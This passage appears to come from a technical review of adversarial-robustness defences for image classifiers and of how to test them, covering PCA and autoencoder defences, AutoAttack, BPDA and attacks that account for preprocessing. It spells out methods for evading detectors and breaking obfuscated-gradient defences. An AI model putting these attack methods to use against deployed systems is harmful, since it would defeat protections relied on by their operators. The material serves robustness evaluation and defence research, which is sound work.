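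An informed attacker can avoid leaving that trace. Carlini and Wagner generated adversarial digits by changing only the leading components, so every later coordinate stayed as it was in the clean image. A detector that uses only the later coordinates then gives both images the same score. On CIFAR-10, the detector uses 573 of the 3,072 coordinates, so an attacker could still change the image along the other 81% of directions. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a penalty to keep the variance normal, but this was difficult to achieve. Restricting the perturbation to the leading components keeps the variance normal automatically.

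*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2020) applies PCA to each image separately, treating its rows of pixels as the data. An ImageNet picture with 224 rows therefore has 224 components. Its detector removes them one by one, starting with the least important, and passes each reconstruction to the network until the predicted label changes. It records the number of components at that point and the network's confidence, and a second classifier uses these two numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

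The experiments covered three ImageNet networks and three attacks (DeepFool, C&W and one that changes as few pixels as possible), with 100 adversarial images for each combination of network and attack. A detector trained on one combination and tested on the others was right 93.36% of the time on average. This is evidence that the pattern isn't specific to one network or attack. But if the detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of clean images, a service that received one adversarial image per thousand would get about 66 false alarms for each adversarial image.

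The attacker in these tests has white-box access to the classifier but is unaware of the detector. Removing a little detail may be enough to reverse the label changes caused by DeepFool, and those caused by C&W unless the attacker requires a margin. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a perturbation that keeps the label wrong when the image is reconstructed from fewer components. If the attacker treats the image's components as fixed at each step, every reconstruction is a linear projection and its gradient is easy to compute. Jere and colleagues report no such attack. They also cite Carlini and Wagner as evidence that PCA is an effective defence against certain attacks, but Carlini and Wagner concluded the opposite.

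### Learned, nonlinear reductions

A neural network called an encoder can compress an image further than PCA, because it can follow curved patterns in the data. The attacker can still compute an exact gradient if the encoder is differentiable, although the encoder's derivatives, unlike B, change from image to image. PCA never makes a perturbation longer, since ‖Bδ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂, but an encoder may stretch a tiny change in the image into a large change in the code, even if the code has few dimensions.

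*Optimal Transport Classifier* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2018) tested whether compression alone was enough to defend a classifier. Its encoder reduced MNIST digits from 784 pixels to 4 numbers and CIFAR-10 images to 16, and a classifier worked from those numbers. Under PGD attack, this system was about as vulnerable as an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and two other photograph collections, and more vulnerable on MNIST.

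The full defence adds a discriminator, a second network used only during training, which pushes the codes of the training images towards a bell-shaped distribution. With the same encoder and classifier, adding the discriminator made the system much more robust on three of the four datasets and somewhat more robust on the fourth. The gain therefore came from constraining the codes rather than from their small number of dimensions.

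Li and colleagues got their best overall results by combining this method with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 0.03, the combination was 51.3% accurate under PGD and 84.0% accurate on clean images, compared with 42.3% and 82.6% for adversarial training alone. This baseline is believable because it is close to what Mądry and colleagues measured at almost the same budget. The MNIST comparison is less convincing because the baseline may have been poorly trained. It scored only 35.4% at a budget of 0.3, even though it was trained at that budget.

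At large budgets on CIFAR-10, the regularised encoder did better without adversarial training than with it. It could really be more robust without that training, or its gradients, even if exact, could be failing to guide PGD to effective attacks. An attack that needs no gradients would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Novelty detection

Reducing dimensions may suit a task that requires less information than classification, such as novelty detection. A novelty detector learns from examples of one class, such as the digit 8, and must flag anything else. A common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates a novel image. An attacker tries to increase the error for familiar images and reduce it for novel ones.

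*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) applies PCA to the compressed image inside an autoencoder. The encoder produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each. One PCA step replaces each list with a single number, and another describes the resulting grid with eight patterns. The system then reverses both steps and rebuilds the image. Lo and colleagues updated the PCA components throughout training and also used adversarial training.

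The table gives results on clean images, then under PGD. For novelty detection, the figure is the probability that a novel image gets a higher error than a familiar one, so chance is 50%. For classification, the figure is accuracy. In the classifier, the PCA module comes just before the final layer.

| Task and budget | No defence | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
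| Novelty, MNIST, 25/255 | 96.4% → 5.1% | 96.1% → 35.7% | 97.3% → 70.6% |
| Novelty, Fashion MNIST, 16/255 | 89.2% → 8.8% | 89.0% → 36.8% | 90.9% → 61.3% |
| Novelty, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.0% → 3.4% | 54.6% → 14.5% | 57.7% → 24.6% |
| Classification, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.0% → 0.0% | 83.3% → 51.2% | 36.0% → 30.6% |

PCA helped the novelty detectors on both clean and attacked images but made the classifier much worse. A detector trained only on the digit 8 can turn every input into an 8 and still work, because a 3 rebuilt as an 8 produces the large error that marks it as novel. A classifier that did this would lose the differences between its classes. Keeping 64 numbers per position instead of one raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 30.6% to 48.3%, but on MNIST it lowered the novelty detector's score under attack from 70.6% to 55.7%.

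The advantage is limited on CIFAR-10, where the defended detector is still worse than chance under attack and only slightly better than chance on clean images. On photographs of manufactured objects with defects, adding PCA to adversarial training raised the score under PGD from 5.3% to 24.3% but lowered the clean score from 65.5% to 63.8%.

Unlike Jere and colleagues, Lo and colleagues attacked the whole system, including PCA. The system's operations are differentiable, so ordinary PGD could use the full gradient. They also tried two attacks designed around the defence. One favoured perturbations that PCA left unchanged, and the other favoured those that moved the compressed image furthest. Neither was stronger than ordinary PGD.

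They also trained a detector with two known digits, 0 and 2. Under PGD, PCA raised its score from 5.2% with adversarial training alone to 41.2%, which is still below chance and well below the 70.6% average for detectors with one known digit. The lower score than with one known digit would be expected if the defence works by discarding everything except the known class, since each additional class gives the system more to preserve.

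## Checking a transformation defence before relying on it

Quilting, thermometer encoding and diffusion purifiers all scored well until someone attacked them more carefully. The checks below can catch tests that are too weak, in one's own work or in a published paper. Carlini and colleagues compiled most of these checks in 2019 from mistakes that had ruined earlier evaluations, and warned against following the list mechanically because a useless defence could pass every item.

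### State the attacker and the budget

To be testable, a claim of robustness must specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. A complete claim might be that an attacker who knows the whole system, and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, can cause a wrong label on no more than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images. The limit on pixel changes has to apply to the image the attacker submits, before any resizing, projection or edge detection.

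To refute the claim, a tester must use an attack that the claim covers. If a paper claims robustness to L2 perturbations of length 1.5, a successful L∞ attack at 0.1 may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't disprove the claim. A paper fails this step if it gives no norm or ε, or if its attacker doesn't know about the transformation.

### Attack everything from the photograph to the label

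Tramèr and colleagues advise testers to include every component of a defence in the attack, especially preprocessing. Kansana and colleagues seem instead to have perturbed finished edge maps, so their results don't show whether edge extraction protects a classifier. A simple safeguard is to save each adversarial photograph and run it through the complete system. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to publish a single command that does this.

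If the attack uses a differentiable replacement for part of the transformation, the tester also has to check the replacement. One way is to weaken the defence and see whether the attack then succeeds. With PCA, the tester can keep all the components, which should leave the network about as vulnerable as an undefended one. With Canny, the tester can lower the thresholds until faint noise fills the map with edges. If accuracy under attack stays high after either change, the attack is probably faulty. For a random defence, the tester can fix the random draw, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness.

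Testing a defence that rejects suspicious images requires a different attack objective. Tramèr and colleagues studied one that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's scores shift too much. Its creators claimed that it detected 71.4% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier labels with abnormal confidence, while C&W produces images very close to the boundary between two classes, and the detector can recognise both. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for perturbations that gave an image the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. The detector caught 17% of these, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. Feature squeezing, which compares the scores of an image before and after a transformation, needs a similar test.

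### Increase the steps until accuracy stops falling

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps and checking whether the model misclassifies more images. They also recommend at least ten random starting points. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients may need over 100,000 queries. EdgeNetRob's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still falling between 10 and 40 steps of PGD, so that attack had not levelled off.

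Accuracy can also level off because the attack is stuck. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size often plateaus after a few steps, however long it runs. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

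The choice of loss can matter even more. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks towards zero as the classifier's confidence in the correct label approaches 100%. If confidence is high enough, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. A defender can cause this by accident, since multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes its confidence but none of its labels. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that such scaling doesn't affect:

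DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all i ≠ y.

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores.

Some results are so implausible that they point to a faulty attack:

- FGSM fools more images than PGD at the same budget.
- Accuracy rises when the attacker gets a larger budget.
- Accuracy stays above the level of guessing at an L∞ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can make every photograph uniformly grey and its edge map empty.
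- Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget, even though the attacker could simply submit a picture of something else.

Plotting accuracy against budget until accuracy reaches zero reveals most of these problems. Tramèr and colleagues saw a warning sign like this in a defence based on generative models. Its creators' attacks did not reduce MNIST accuracy to zero even at a budget of 0.5. At 0.3, trying a few thousand random perturbations per image pushed accuracy below 50%, mainly because the defence's scores varied so much between runs.

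### Try attacks that don't use the gradient

A gradient gives the attacker extra information, so an attack that uses it should do better than one that doesn't. If the gradient-free attack does better, the defence is probably obfuscating the gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this image by image, because an average may hide a few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. They also recommend trying an attack that uses only the model's final label, and a search through many random perturbations.

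Testing with random noise alone is weak evidence that a defence is secure. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows why gradient-free attacks are needed. In each layer of a network, it keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is valid only over a tiny distance. Canny's thresholds and non-maximum suppression also produce abrupt changes. In its original evaluation, a version of the defence with adversarial training had 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts. Tramèr and colleagues found that even 400 steps of ordinary PGD made no steady progress. When they instead estimated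 the general slope of the loss by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations around the image, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

Transfer attacks, which build the adversarial images on a different network, can also get around a bad gradient. Carlini and colleagues advise using a network as similar as possible to the defended one and building images that it assigns to the wrong label with high confidence. An adversarially trained network is also a good source, and images that fool several networks transfer better still. But Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or lower.

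Ordinary preprocessing can also make transfer attacks look weaker. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that earlier studies often fed adversarial images straight into the target network, skipping its usual resizing and cropping. The attacks were less effective with those steps restored. A tester should therefore give the undefended network its normal preprocessing as well, because otherwise the effect of resizing may be mistaken for an effect of the new transformation.

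### What AutoAttack can and cannot establish

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the DLR loss. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the classifier's scores. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

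They ran it on 49 published models that don't use randomness. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models at a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
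| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan and colleagues, 2020 | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

The first row shows a trustworthy test, in which three different gradient attacks agree to within half a point and the gradient-free attack does worse. In the second row, the wrong loss alone would have nearly doubled the apparent robustness. In the third, Square Attack beats every gradient attack, which is a clear sign of obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack also lowers accuracy only to 18.50% there, although Tramèr and colleagues lowered it to almost zero for this kind of defence.

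AutoAttack is particularly unreliable when the transformation isn't differentiable. Three of its four attacks need a gradient, and Canny's thresholds make it zero. The result then depends on Square Attack, which left the model in the last row with 71.43% accuracy when the true figure was at most 0.26%. A tester can repair the gradient attacks with BPDA but has to choose a differentiable replacement for the transformation, so the test is no longer automatic. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

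A recent example on the public leaderboard RobustBench is MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations of a network's internal values around their averages. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-10 model appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but with BPDA the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original model. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original model, so the apparent gain again became a small loss under the better attack. Neither entry has a warning in the leaderboard's column for potentially unreliable AutoAttack results.

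When a defence is random, the AutoAttack software shows only an "easy-to-miss warning" that suggests a special version, according to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024). That version contains only gradient attacks, which can fail when gradients are obfuscated. The paper also reports severe obfuscation in fully differentiable models, so a tester shouldn't skip gradient-free attacks just because the software returns a gradient.

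### Count the failures image by image

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on 1,000 images. The classifier labels 600 correctly under attack A and 550 under attack B, but only 420 under both. Reporting only the stronger attack would give a robust accuracy of 55%. But an attacker can try both on each image and use whichever works, so robust accuracy is at most 42%.

In this example, 400 images fail under attack A, 450 under attack B and 580 under at least one, so 270 fail under both, 130 only under A and 180 only under B. Two thorough attacks should break mostly the same images. Across Croce and Hein's 49 models, accuracy under all four attacks combined was never more than 2.2 points below accuracy under the best single attack. Here the gap is 13 points, which suggests that neither attack was close to thorough and that a third would probably break more images.

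The 1,000 images are also only a sample. With an observed share p of n images, the 95% margin is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 · √(0.42 × 0.58/1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or 3 percentage points. On a new set of images, these two attacks would therefore leave accuracy somewhere between about 39% and 45%. With 100 images the margin would be nearly 10 points, and with 10,000 about 1 point. The margin doesn't allow for better attacks, which could push accuracy well below 39%.

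A difference of 2 points between two defences tested on separate samples of 1,000 images is weak evidence that one is better. Running both on the same images and counting those on which only one fails gives a better comparison.

### Attackers who must first discover the transformation

Attackers who don't know the transformation struggle at first. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied attackers who can submit images to a system and see only the resulting labels. With an ordinary preprocessing step in front of an ImageNet classifier, standard attacks needed perturbations up to about seven times as large, and more tuning and longer runs didn't close the gap.

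Most of the extra length comes from changes to pixels that resizing discards. A system that shrinks images from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side by keeping one pixel from each block keeps about one pixel in 21. An attacker who spreads a perturbation evenly over the full image therefore needs √21, or about 4.6, times the L2 length needed without resizing. The measurements match this closely, with the average length for one attack rising from 4.6 without resizing to 21.2 with it.

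An attacker who knows about the resizing can shrink the image first, attack the small version, and then work out the shortest change to the original that produces the same small image. If M is the matrix that does the resizing, u the small image and u′ its adversarial version, the answer is

x′ = x + M⁺(u′ − u),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. PCA is also a matrix, and for PCA M⁺ is simply Bᵀ, so the same method works there. With cropping, this attack brought the perturbations back to almost the same length as for a classifier without preprocessing.

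Keeping a common transformation secret gives little protection, because an attacker can identify common preprocessing steps from the system's answers, often with only a few hundred queries, and then reuse that knowledge for every later image. Even the least efficient attack that accounted for the preprocessing outperformed every attack that didn't.

Canny would be harder to bypass in this way. The method requires a transformation that gives the same result when applied twice as when applied once, and whose output can vary continuously. Running Canny on a line drawing tends to outline both sides of each line, so a second pass usually changes the result, and an edge map contains only black and white. Sitawarin and colleagues also developed an attack for steps such as rounding and JPEG compression, but it needs a differentiable version of the step. An attacker would have to supply one for Canny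 and also discover the blur and thresholds used.

Attackers who can't identify the preprocessing can prepare for several possibilities at once. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) proposes averaging the loss over face crops and resizing methods, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on any one of them. EOT uses the same kind of averaging to attack defences that choose their transformations at random.

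### Compare the defence with the alternatives

The tester should first compare the defended network with an undefended network of the same design. An attack that can't break the undefended network doesn't work. If the two networks are equally robust, the transformation adds nothing, which is what Carlini and Wagner found when they put PCA in front of a convolutional network. When a defence combines several changes, the tester should also remove them one at a time to find out which ones matter.

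The second comparison is with adversarial training. RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 model in April 2026 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, up from 66.56% for the leader in 2021. On ImageNet, the record under AutoAttack was about 59.6% in mid-2024, at the leaderboard's budget of 4/255. A new defence has to beat such figures to be the most robust available. But the CIFAR-10 leader is a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, so it is fairer to compare a transformation with adversarial training of the same network on the same data.

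Papers should also compare a new defence's accuracy with the accuracy that earlier defences retained under the strongest later attack. If an earlier defence claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

Clean accuracy matters because most images that a system receives may be harmless. If a share q of them is adversarial, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy.

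On CIFAR-10, EdgeNetRob had 79.21% clean accuracy and 33.08% robust accuracy, while the undefended network had 91.89% clean accuracy and almost zero robust accuracy. If those robust figures are accurate, EdgeNetRob gives more correct answers overall only when more than about 28% of images are adversarial. It could still be worthwhile below that share if errors on adversarial images do much more harm than errors on ordinary images. For a defence that rejects images, the tester should also report how many harmless images it rejects at each setting.

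### Whether testing has become harder

By 2020, nearly all new defences included some kind of adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke the thirteen they examined using only existing techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an older defence without adapting it to the new one. They conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

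Retesting a published defence takes a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that when Athalye and his co-authors examined the defences of 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating their security. In 2019, roughly one paper retested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. A reader should therefore check whether anyone other than the defence's creators has attacked it, and whether the creators released the code and trained model that would make such an attack practical.

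*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate as research has moved to large language models, which have no single well-defined task to protect. Security is much easier to judge for an image classifier with a fixed set of labels and a stated perturbation budget, but the problem remains unsolved there too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training still works in practice, but scales poorly to larger models, doesn't generalize to other kinds of attack, and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.
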